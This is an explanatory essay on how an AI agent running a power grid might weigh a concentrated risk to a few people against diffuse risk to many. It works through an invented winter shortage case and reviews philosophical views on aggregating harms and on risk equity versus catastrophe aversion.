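# How AI agents that run infrastructure should trade concentrated individual harm against diffuse systemic harm

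## The choice an infrastructure agent faces

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that chooses or carries out operating actions on a physical service, such as electricity or water, with limited human input. Running such a service sometimes means choosing who bears a danger. In a flood, a dam operator can open the gates and submerge a few farmhouses downstream, or hold the water back and accept a small chance that the dam fails above a city. Opening the gates does concentrated harm, which is severe harm, or a high chance of it, to a few people. Holding the water back does diffuse harm, which is a small loss, or a small chance of a large one, to each of many people. Human operators have long made such choices. Once software makes or largely determines them, someone has to settle in advance what rule it follows, who may set that rule, and how anyone can check the choices afterwards.

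### The winter shortage case

The winter shortage case and its figures are invented, and simple enough to work through by hand. On a cold evening, a regional grid is short of power for six hours, and the agent that runs it has three options.

Option A disconnects one district of 20,000 people for all six hours so that the rest of the grid keeps running, which engineers call load shedding. Forty people in the district rely on medical equipment at home, such as ventilators, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of dying before the power returns.

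Under option B, the agent disconnects nobody and covers the gap from its reserves, the spare generating capacity that a grid keeps ready in case a plant fails. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If a large plant stops while reserves are thin, protective equipment may disconnect other plants and lines to save them from damage, which spreads the failure. Systemic harm is harm that arises when the failure of one part of a linked system spreads to others. Here the thin reserves add a 1 in 2,000 chance of a blackout that kills 300 of the region's 4 million people.

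Option C rotates the cut through ten districts like the one in option A, and each district loses power for 36 minutes. Four hundred people on medical equipment lose power, and each faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of death.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at added risk of death | 40 | 4 million | 400 |
| Average chance of death for each | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 27 million | 1 in 20,000 |
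| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain loss of power, in person-hours | 120,000 | none | 120,000 |

Expected deaths are the sum of all possible deaths, each multiplied by its probability. In A, forty people at a 1 in 200 risk make 0.2 expected deaths. In B, 300 deaths at 1 in 2,000 make 0.15. An agent that counted nothing else would rank C first, B second and A last. But A and B would tie if the true chance of the blackout were 1 in 1,500, and probably no one can estimate the chance of a rare cascading failure that precisely.

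Option C looks so good because it assumes that a cut one-tenth as long carries one-hundredth of the risk. This makes sense if most home equipment has a backup battery that lasts an hour or two, which would cover a 36-minute cut but not most of a six-hour one. If the risk were simply proportional to the length of the cut, each of the 400 people would face a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying, and option C would lead to 0.2 expected deaths, the same as option A. Where the assumption holds, C beats A under almost any rule, since it involves the same number of person-hours without power and puts nobody in such serious danger. The agent has to choose between A and B when rotation is impossible, for instance because the shortage sits behind one damaged line or because crews would have to throw the switches by hand.

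### Four questions inside one choice

People might care about how evenly the risk falls as well as the number of expected deaths. Under option A, a person on a ventilator in the chosen district has a 1 in 200 chance of dying, while nearly everyone else in the region faces no risk. Under option B, the average resident's chance of dying is more than 100,000 times smaller than 1 in 200.

People on medical equipment would probably be the first to die in a blackout, so their risk under option B is higher than the average of 1 in 27 million. If they make up the same share of the region as they do of the district, there are 8,000 of them. If all 300 deaths fell in that group, each member would face a chance of about 1 in 53,000 of dying under B. That is still much better than 1 in 200, and better than the 1 in 20,000 that option C imposes on the people it disconnects. A ventilator user who knew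 that her district was on the rotation list would therefore have reason to prefer B, even though C is expected to kill far fewer people overall.

The options also differ in whether anyone can name the possible victims in advance. An identified person is someone known beforehand to be the one who bears the harm. Before carrying out option A, a utility with a register of medical customers could list the forty people who would bear the risk, although nobody could tell which of them, if any, would die. No such list exists for option B. Its expected harm is a fraction of a statistical life, meaning one expected death across a group when nobody knows who will die. Neither option has a perfectly identified victim, so arguments about identified people apply to option A only in a weakened form.

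Finally, the deaths may come one at a time or all together. If the forty risks in option A are independent, there is an 82 percent chance that nobody dies, a 16 percent chance of one death, and a chance of less than 2 percent of two or more. Option B has only two outcomes, no added deaths or 300. This difference counts against option B only if one thinks that 300 deaths in one night are worse than 300 deaths scattered over many years.

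Safety regulators have standard measures for two of these concerns. Individual risk is the chance per year that a given person dies from an activity. Societal risk is the chance that one event kills many people at once. The table covers a single evening, but an agent would face many, so calculating either risk requires knowing how often shortages occur. Suppose there are two such shortages each winter. An agent that chose option A and the same district both times would expose each ventilator user there to an individual risk of about 1 in 100 a year. Alternating between two districts would halve that risk without changing the expected number of deaths. An agent that always chose option B would keep individual risk very low but create a societal risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year that 300 people die in one event.

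Repetition also changes how the agent's record would look. Suppose there are two shortages a year. Always choosing A results in a death about every five shortages, so the public would see deaths within a few winters. If the agent always chooses B, a catastrophe kills 300 people once in every 2,000 shortages on average, or once in a thousand years, so its record would probably show no deaths for as long as anyone monitored it.

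### Two things that "diffuse" can mean

Diffuse harm can mean a small chance of death or a small certain loss for each of many people, and the two add up differently. Option B spreads small chances of death over 4 million people, which add up to 0.15 expected deaths, the same kind of harm as option A. Option C also imposes a certain loss, leaving 200,000 people without light and heating for 36 minutes each. However many of these losses are added together, the total is still inconvenience. Whether enough of it can outweigh a death is a moral question that arithmetic alone cannot settle.

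The choice between B and C depends on that question. Moving from B to C prevents 0.13 expected deaths but adds 120,000 person-hours without power, or roughly 920,000 person-hours for each expected death avoided. This figure is slightly too favorable to B because it leaves out the power people would lose in a blackout. If a blackout reached all 4 million residents and lasted 60 hours, the expected loss of power under B would equal the certain loss under C, and B's only remaining advantage would be that most of the time nothing happens.

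### What AI does in utilities in late 2026

The AI that utilities describe is still some way from an agent that makes this choice by itself. Most of it makes predictions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) named demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs among the main applications, and reported that uneven outputs and outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, serves more than 27 million customers. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) listed two machine-learning tools in current use. One forecasts the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags odd price movements in the electricity market. By December 2026, ERCOT was also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning, the studies that come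 before a new plant or large customer joins the grid (Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026).

Forecasting bears on life and death because a good forecast is one way to avoid a winter power shortage. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is adopting Google's weather model partly for this reason. Its finance chief told Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* that an error of one degree can shift the utility's power needs by about 100 megawatts, and that running short on a freezing day can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find failing equipment early. Nobody has a full count of such uses. New York's regulator, which has ordered utilities to file an inventory, called the extent of AI in their operations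 unclear.

A smaller group of tools helps operators and engineers directly. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built an application that lets control-room staff ask about alarms in plain English. Its latest updates include "basic suggested actions" (EPRI, 2026). With a second EPRI tool, an engineer approves the scope of grid studies, a group of AI agents runs them, and the engineer reviews the results. Argonne National Laboratory has tested an assistant called GridMind on standard grid models. GridMind gets its numerical results from established engineering software and uses a language model for reasoning and explanation.

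The most agent-like system in daily use may be the one at the California grid operator. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, describes a set of AI agents that review more than 500 planned-outage requests each night in under eight minutes. In a planned outage, an owner takes a plant or line out of service, usually for maintenance. The agents check each request against grid models and past cases and flag anomalies, and human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, so the article may overpraise it, but a vendor has little reason to understate how much its product does alone.

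Closer to the machinery, fixed control logic has long acted without waiting for a person. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, reports that some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models that balance load or keep equipment in a known safe state. Large language models mostly sit further away, in business networks. The agencies advise that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control, meaning decisions that bear on physical harm to people or property. Choosing between options A, B and C seems to be a decision of this kind.

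### What is planned, and who still acts

The US government is funding faster and more capable tools. The Genesis Mission, which combines AI, supercomputers and scientific instruments to speed up research, had a first-year total of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). For the program's grid effort, the department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10 percent, though it concedes that utilities have a low tolerance for risk. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the funding covers grid operations and real-time support for operators as well as connection studies.

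Much of this is planning work. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project to build a model that can simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to speed up decisions about adding new loads. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes work on fast approximate models that estimate outage risk and stability margins for near-real-time use, with human review as part of validation. An agent would need estimates like these to put a number on option B.

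Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy is using AI to automate the control of nuclear reactors. Santee Cooper told Utility Dive that it will use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously. The utility declined to name the processes but promised to keep accountability and risk management with people.

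As far as utilities have disclosed, people still take nearly all the consequential actions that fixed automation does not. Software forecasts the shortage, sorts the alarms and may suggest a response, but a human operator decides whom to disconnect. Some obstacles to changing this are practical. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists confidential grid data that developers cannot train on, the open question of how an AI system would fit a certification regime, and extreme events that no model has seen in training. A six-hour winter shortage is close to a typical extreme event.

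AI still influences the choice when a human controls the final step. An operator with four minutes to act will often take the option the screen ranks first, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it. Even a maintenance list can involve the same trade-off. Software that ranks repairs by the number of customers on each line will send the crew to the suburb before the farm road, even if someone on the farm road needs a ventilator at night.

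## Moral arguments about adding up small harms

Ranking repairs by the number of customers on each line means assuming that enough small losses outweigh a large one. Philosophers call adding up different people's gains and losses "aggregation", and they have argued about it for half a century. Most of their positions also apply to an infrastructure agent.

### Headaches and speed limits

Full aggregation is the view that a large enough number of small harms is worse than any single large one. Norcross (1997) defended it in *Comparing Harms* with a chain of comparisons. Most people would agree that some number of mild headaches is worse than one sprained ankle, and that some number of sprains is worse than one broken ankle. At the end of the chain, some number of mutilations is presumably worse than one death. Suppose every comparison in between holds, and "worse than" is transitive (if X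 is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z). Then some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

To avoid that conclusion, one has to reject a link in the chain or give up transitivity. Rejecting the top link means believing that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity leaves some decisions with no best option. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between killing one person, breaking a million legs and causing ten billion headaches. If the legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs and the death worse than the headaches, then every option is worse than another, and a dispatch program that relied on such comparisons could not rank its options from best to worst.

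Norcross's other argument starts from speed limits. Hardly anyone thinks that the United States must impose a national limit of 50 miles per hour, although it would very probably save many lives a year and the only loss would be convenience. Norcross considers and rejects eight possible differences between this trade and the one with headaches. The difference between killing and letting die matters most for a grid, because cutting off a district looks more like doing harm than running reserves thin does. He replies that even if killing is worse than letting die, letting enough people die is at least as bad as one killing. So the distinction might give extra weight to the 0.2 expected deaths in option A, but they could still be weighed against other harms.

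The speed-limit argument shows that people accept such trades, but they may be wrong to do so. It also matters that most people who die on the roads had gained from faster traffic. Norcross answers that some victims are pedestrians, and that killing a headache sufferer would seem no better if someone cured her headache first. But a driver accepts a small risk in advance to get something she wants, which is not much like being cured and then killed.

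### Taurek's coin

*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) argues that the number of people harmed does not matter, even when each would suffer an equal harm. Taurek imagines having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He would do the same if it were fifty people against one. His reason is that no one suffers the combined harm. Each of the five would lose one life, just as David would, and many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

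Part of Taurek's argument is that David could keep the drug if he owned it, and that an outsider may do whatever David may do. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) questions this step. Taurek thinks that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, then an outsider may save the man's arm too. The obvious difference is that the man would lose his own arm by saving the stranger, while the outsider would lose nothing.

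Taurek's coin toss suits a utility badly in any case. He sets aside special obligations, and he thinks an army doctor with a duty to treat five soldiers would still have that duty even if he preferred to treat a foreign friend. A grid operator likewise has a duty to serve all its customers. Taurek also concedes that one loss can be so much greater than another that the person with less at stake ought to give way, and that an outsider would then side with the person who has more to lose. Losing a life is surely that much worse than losing lighting for half an hour, and on his reasoning this would hold however many people lost their lighting.

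### The transmitter room

The best-known example in this debate comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram, posting during the 2006 tournament and perhaps not quite seriously, thought the example failed as an appeal to common moral convictions.

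The judgment rests on Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The original version of the theory compares complaints only one person against another. Jones's complaint about an hour of shocks is stronger than any single viewer's complaint about missing 15 minutes of football, and the viewers cannot pool theirs. By the same rule, someone whom a power cut would kill has a stronger complaint than any one of the 4 million people whose lights would otherwise go out.

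Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, keeps the verdict but now calls it a mistake to ban adding up harms altogether, because a moral principle has to take everyone's reasons into account. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger from a rising tide or five strangers on another rock. The one stranger has to consider all the people who would drown if the rescuer saved her. Her reason for wanting to live balances the same reason in one of the five, which leaves the reasons of the other four unbalanced. So she cannot reasonably reject a principle of saving the greater number.

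Jones still comes first because reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The station has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and they may have paid for it. Scanlon argues that the obligation this creates lapses when someone is in agony, much as a promise can lapse when a stranger urgently needs help, so there is nothing to add up. Audience size would matter if the station were choosing when to do routine maintenance. A grid operator could likewise count customers when scheduling planned outages, without having to weigh that count against a life. Scanlon admits that he has no general test of relevance. He also knows of no satisfactory account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

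Contractualism applies to principles rather than single acts, because small burdens on the same person can add up over time. This matters for software that will make the same choice every winter. If its rule always cuts service to the same district, that district might have a very good complaint about the rule, even if it has no good complaint about a single cut.

### Claims that are close enough to count

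Limited aggregation is a compromise that counts smaller harms only if they are close enough in severity to the largest harm at stake. Frances Kamm, who developed the idea, argues that each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save someone's life, so no number of sore throats can outweigh the life. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Rationing irrelevant utilities and inter vs intrapersonal distribution* (2012) describes a case in which she goes further. A doctor can save either A or B, and saving A would also cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks that neither one sore throat nor a million should tip the choice, though saving C's leg might. This seems to imply that if two districts each had forty ventilator users, an agent choosing which district to cut power to should ignore that one has 5,000 more ordinary customers, though most grid operators would probably disagree.

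In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned limited aggregation into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then satisfies the relevant claims with the greatest total strength.

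Critics complained that the line between relevant and irrelevant claims looks arbitrary. Voorhoeve (2015) replies with a test in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. The claim of a person facing a smaller loss is relevant if morality would permit her to prevent that loss rather than save a stranger from the larger one. She may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death. No number of headaches outweighs a death, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid one. By this test, a 36-minute power cut is irrelevant to a death, but a week without heating in January might be relevant.

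Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. Sixty-four percent answered as his rule requires. Another 31 percent thought that no number of either harm could outweigh the death, and 4 percent thought that enough of either could. Few respondents therefore accepted full aggregation, at least when the question was about headaches, but he warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers.

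Kamm does not accept Voorhoeve's test. Voorhoeve writes in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* that she has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death, a position he finds absurd as a policy for a health service. Kamm (2015) replies in *Bioethical Prescriptions* that nobody has a duty to lose several fingers to save a life, but that an impartial allocator should not weigh the fingers as their owner would. A utility is an impartial allocator, so her objection would apply to an agent that used Voorhoeve's test.

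### Rankings that change when the list grows

A stranger problem with limited aggregation is that adding a third option can reverse the choice between the first two, even when the third is not chosen. Suppose a utility has one repair crew, which can spare either 100,000 people a night without heating or 200 people a stay in the hospital. Suppose also that a cold night is relevant to a hospital stay but not to a death, and that a hospital stay is relevant to a death. If these are the only two jobs, the crew goes to the 100,000. If a third job comes in that would save one life, the cold nights stop counting, and the crew goes to the 200 because 200 hospital stays outweigh one death.

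Voorhoeve defends his rule against this charge, and his rationale suggests an answer. A person can claim heating ahead of a neighbor's hospital stay but not ahead of a neighbor's life, so a threatened life changes what the others can claim. That reply seems fair when a person decides once. It is less reassuring when software decides, because whoever writes the list of options could change the outcome by adding one that the agent will never choose.

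Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* raises related problems for cases where each side has a mixture of claims. If 100,000 cold nights outweigh one hospital stay, it seems they should still outweigh it when a death is added to each side. But the added deaths make the cold nights irrelevant and leave the hospital stay relevant, so the rule now favors preventing the hospital stay. Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's objections. Even if the defense works, the rule would give odd results on a grid. When nearly every district has someone on a ventilator, both sides nearly always include a possible death, and ordinary customers' losses would hardly ever count.

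### Prospects before, losses after

Voorhoeve discusses only decisions whose outcomes are certain. Options A and B are both gambles, so an agent also needs a view about risk. It could judge the options ex ante, by each person's prospects before the event, or ex post, by the losses of whoever is actually harmed.

A maintenance shortcut might spare each of 4 million people a short outage but give each an independent 1 in 1 million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths would be four, and the chance of at least one would be 98 percent. On an ex ante view, each resident compares a certain nuisance with a tiny risk, about the same as that of driving a couple of hundred miles. If everyone would rather have the risk than the outage, nobody has a complaint. On an ex post view, someone will almost surely die so that others can avoid an inconvenience, and that person's complaint is at least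 as strong as Jones's.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) is the best-known defense of the ex ante view. Frick imagines a government choosing a vaccine for a million children who would otherwise die. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a limp. The other leaves almost all of them unharmed but has a small chance of failing in each child, so some will almost certainly die. Frick argues that the government can justify the riskier vaccine to every child, because it gives each of them the better prospect. If doctors knew which children it would fail, those children could object. An ex post view seems to forbid the riskier vaccine whether or not doctors know this. It also has trouble justifying roads, parcel deliveries and power lines, which bring small benefits to many people but eventually cause someone's death.

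Full aggregators also argue from small risks of death. Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that one death is less bad than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, which amounts to five expected deaths. But that risk is less bad for them than a day-long headache each, so one death is less bad than five million headaches. An ex ante contractualist can accept the second comparison but reject the first if the one person knows in advance that she will die.

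Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* sums up two objections to ex ante views, that such views can justify objectionable rules and that they give moral weight to irrelevant information about who the victims are. For an example of an objectionable rule, suppose a utility draws lots each autumn for the one district that will take every power cut that winter. With 200 districts in the draw, each resident might favor the plan beforehand. Frick answers that a plan with several stages must be justifiable to each person at every stage. When the utility is about to cut the power, ventilator users in the losing district can object to a 1 in 200 chance of death, even if they favored the lottery.

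Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) argues that the rule of minimizing the strongest individual complaint fails whether complaints rest on prospects or on outcomes. Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) also argues against limited aggregation. Roughly, it seems right to spare one person a migraine rather than remove a 1 in 100 million chance of death from someone else. But an agent that makes this choice for a billion different pairs of people will almost surely let several people die to prevent migraines. Limited aggregation forbids that trade, even though each decision seemed right. Horton concludes that only full aggregation is defensible.

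This objection seems especially serious for software, which could make the same small decision a billion times. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that we should judge the whole policy, as Scanlon judges principles. But if the policy is wrong because of the deaths it will cause, at least some of the individual choices must be wrong too, and it is hard to say which. Suikkanen tries to avoid the problems on both sides with a mixed view that compares both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under.

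### Whether a name should matter

An ex ante view can seem to favor identified people, and Norcross thinks such favoritism has no moral basis. He imagines a governor who orders the killing of the survivors of a disaster in New York. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether the governor records their names first or drops a hydrogen bomb so that nobody can ever learn who they were. Norcross grants that people give more readily to one child whose story they have seen on television, but he treats this as a fact about psychology. Researchers have also studied this tendency in experiments on identified victims.

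The best case for protecting identified people is that their risk is often concentrated. If a policy puts nearly all the danger on one known woman, no one can tell her that it was a good bet for her too. Her complaint rests on the size of her risk, and her name is only a sign of it. In option A, the utility's register names forty people who each face a 1 in 200 chance of death. If nobody consulted the register, the 0.2 expected deaths would seem to be spread over all 20,000 residents of the district, at 1 in 100,000 each. An agent that judged prospects only by what it happened to know would estimate a listed person's risk as 500 times lower after losing the list, and so would find option A easier to justify to them. An ex ante rule would have to use what the utility could easily find out, or it would reward ignorance.

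### Applying the rules to the shortage

The table below applies the main positions to the choice between options A and B, and to a choice between one certain death and a 36-minute outage for 4 million people. We assume for now that the outage itself injures nobody.

| Rule | A or B | One known person dies, or 4 million lose power | One unknown person dies, or 4 million lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
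| Full aggregation | B, narrowly | Depends on how bad an outage is | The same |
| One-to-one, ex ante | B, by a wide margin | Accept the outage | Accept the death |
| One-to-one, ex post | B, if unlikely losses weigh less | Accept the outage | Accept the outage |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | B, by a wide margin | Accept the outage | Accept the death |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | B, narrowly | Accept the outage | Accept the outage |

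All five rules favor B at the stated odds, but for different reasons. The rules that count deaths favor B only because it has slightly fewer expected deaths, an advantage that would disappear if the blackout were a third more likely. Both options could kill someone, so a one-to-one ex post rule has to discount a loss by the chance that anyone suffers it, which is 18 percent under A and 0.05 percent under B.

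The ex ante rules favor B even when the chance of a blackout is much too high. Even if the blackout were certain to come and kill 300 people, the average resident's chance of dying would be about 1 in 13,000, still far below 1 in 200. The rules do a little better if all the deaths fall on the region's 8,000 ventilator users. They would then favor A once the chance of a blackout passed 13 percent. At that point, the expected number of deaths is 40 under B and 0.2 under A. It is hard to believe that an agent should accept this, so an ex ante rule probably needs a separate limit on total deaths. Frick allows for something like this, and treats individual complaints as one moral consideration among others.

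Under every rule except full aggregation, the outage is acceptable if it saves a known person. Under full aggregation, the answer depends on how bad an hour without power is compared with an hour of lost life. Thirty-six minutes without power for 4 million people is 2.4 million person-hours, or about 274 years. If an hour without power is a tenth as bad as an hour of lost life, the outage is as bad as losing 27 years of life, which is less than a young adult has left but more than most 80-year-olds have. When nobody can know who would die, each resident's risk is 1 in 4 million, and under the ex ante rules the power should stay on.

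Real outages do injure people, however. If the region has 8,000 ventilator users and a 36-minute cut gives each a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, the cut would cause 0.4 expected deaths. A six-hour cut would cause 40. Under the rules that count deaths, the agent would then let the one person die. A strict one-to-one ex ante comparison would still protect her if her identity were known, because no ventilator user would face more than a 1 in 200 chance of death.

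## Why equal risk and fewer disasters can conflict

Ex ante rules favor option B even when a blackout is quite likely, because they compare the size of each person's risk and ignore how many people would die together. Many people would want an infrastructure agent to spread danger evenly, a preference called risk equity. They would also want it to favor many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected deaths, which is called catastrophe aversion. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that these two preferences conflict. His proof assumes that individual risks are independent, so that one person's death doesn't change the probability of anyone else's. That assumption often fails on a power grid, and its failure matters more than the conflict itself.

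### Two people and one transfer

Equalizing two people's risks can make it more likely that both die, even if expected deaths stay the same. Suppose one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has an independent 1/4 chance, so expected deaths are 0.75. If we lower the first person's chance by 1/8 and raise the second's by 1/8, each has a 3/8 chance and expected deaths are still 0.75. But the chance that both die rises from 8/64 to 9/64, the chance that neither dies rises from 24/64 to 25/64, and the chance that exactly one dies falls from 32/64 to 30/64.

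Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give a short proof of the general result. It uses variance, which measures how widely the number of deaths swings around its average. A person with probability *p* of dying contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and the contributions of independent risks simply add up. The variance of the total is therefore

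Σ*p* − Σ*p*²

The first sum is the expected number of deaths, which the transfer does not change. The second sum shrinks as the probabilities get closer together, so the variance rises. If the transfer moves an amount δ from a person with risk *p*₁ to a person with a lower risk *p*₂, the variance rises by 2δ(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − δ), which is positive as long as the second person does not end up at higher risk than the first. In the example, the variance rises from 14/32 to 15/32.

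A higher variance does not always mean a worse distribution of deaths, so Bernard and colleagues also use a stricter test. By this test, one distribution is more catastrophic than another with the same average if no planner who minds each additional death at least as much as the one before would prefer it. If the risks are independent, equalizing them makes the distribution more catastrophic by this test too, however many people are involved.

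Keeney considered a planner who scores outcomes only by the number of deaths. The transfer above moves 2/64 of probability from "one death", half to "no deaths" and half to "two deaths". A planner who likes the transfer must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. A planner who scores by expected deaths is indifferent between these options, so that score promotes neither equal risk nor fewer disasters. A planner can still care about equality, but the score must then include who bore the risk as well as how many people died.

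### When the risks are linked

Risks can be made equal without making a disaster more likely. Take the extreme case where one person is sure to die and another is sure to live. Giving each of them a separate coin toss would make their chances equal, but would also create a 1/4 chance that both die. Using a single coin toss to choose who dies would also make their chances equal, and there would still be exactly one death.

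Bernard and colleagues work out what happens when risks depend on each other like this. They use the same pair of risks and the same transfer, but link the two deaths in different ways.

| | Each person's chance of death | Neither dies | Exactly one dies | Both die | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 1/2 and 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.44 |
| After, independent | 3/8 each | 25/64 | 30/64 | 9/64 | 0.47 |
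| After, case D | 3/8 each | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.44 |
| After, case E | 3/8 each | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.19 |
| After, case F | 3/8 each | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 0.94 |

Each person has a 3/8 chance of dying in both case E and case F. In E, at most one of them can die, as if they had drawn lots. In F, whatever kills one also kills the other, so the chance that both die is also 3/8.

In case D, the correlation between the two deaths is about −0.07, and the distribution of the number of deaths is the same as before the transfer. Equalizing makes joint death more likely if the correlation is higher than this and less likely if it is lower. More generally, Bernard and colleagues show that Keeney's conflict remains whenever a transfer between two people leaves the correlation between their deaths unchanged or raises it.

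A grid operator can sometimes equalize risk without making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose two districts each have forty ventilator users, and a shortage requires cutting off one district. If the agent always cuts off the first, its forty users face a 1 in 200 chance of death and the other forty face none. If it tosses a coin at each shortage, all eighty face a 1 in 400 chance. The number of deaths has the same probability distribution under both policies, because only one district loses power at a time. Once the coin has landed, though, users in the district that is cut off still face the full 1 in 200 chance.

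With more than two people, correlations between pairs are not enough to judge a policy. Bernard and colleagues construct a case with three people in which no pair is correlated before or after the transfer. The transfer raises the variance from 5/8 to 6/8 but lowers the chance that all three die from 1/8 to zero. They also point out that new technology can change equality and correlation at the same time. A better navigation system might narrow the gap in risk between good and bad drivers, but a bug in it could crash every car on the same day.

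### How large each effect is

The winter shortage case shows how lopsided these effects are. The forty independent risks in option A have a variance of 0.1990. If risk is proportional to the length of the cut, option C exposes 400 people to a risk of 1 in 2,000 each, which gives the same 0.2 expected deaths. Its variance is 0.1999, less than half a percent higher. However thinly the agent spreads the risk, the variance cannot exceed 0.2 while the risks stay independent.

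Suppose instead that a single cause, such as a firmware fault in a model of backup battery they all own, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing all 400 people and otherwise kills none. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but the variance is 400 times higher, at about 80. Even a correlation of 0.0025 between every pair of people would double the variance compared with independent deaths. Spreading the risk from 40 people to 400 raised the variance by only about as much as a correlation of 0.00001 would.

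So Keeney's conflict is real but tiny when individual risks are small, and an agent that wants fewer disasters should look for common causes first. Option B has fewer expected deaths than option A, but its variance is about 45 because one blackout would kill 300 people together. Spreading the risk over 4 million people has almost nothing to do with this. If those people faced the same average risk independently, the variance would be only 0.15, lower than under option A. Option A's variance would also rise, to about 8, if a late repair crew put all forty ventilator users in danger at once, so that all or none of them died.

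This doesn't prove that an agent should be averse to catastrophes. Bernard and colleagues say it is not obvious that society should be. Researchers have surveyed the public about this aversion, and some regulators build it into criterion lines, which limit how often an event may kill a given number of people.

### Whose caution the agent should copy

Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that how cautious an artificial agent should be depends on whom it stands in for. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The artificial agent could be a proxy for a "low-level" agent, such as the owner of a self-driving car or the person who used to make the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who settles many of these decisions at once.

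In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, although it saves half a life fewer on average. Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. If software stands in for such people, it should copy their caution or let them set how cautious it is. When a designer does not know how cautious a user is, one attractive principle is to give the software the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

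The same choice looks different to a designer who must settle a hundred such choices in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. At this scale, caution almost certainly saves fewer lives, so the designer has good reason to make the software risk neutral, meaning that it considers only the expected number of lives saved. Thoma does not think this settles the matter, because risk-neutral machines would sometimes act against even the considered judgment of the people they replace, and governments or companies would gain control over choices that individuals used to make.

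For an infrastructure agent, option A is the cautious choice because it makes 300 deaths in one night practically impossible, although it has slightly more expected deaths than option B. A dispatcher who faces this choice once in a career might well prefer A, but a regulator who oversees many grids would seem to have Thoma's reason to prefer B.

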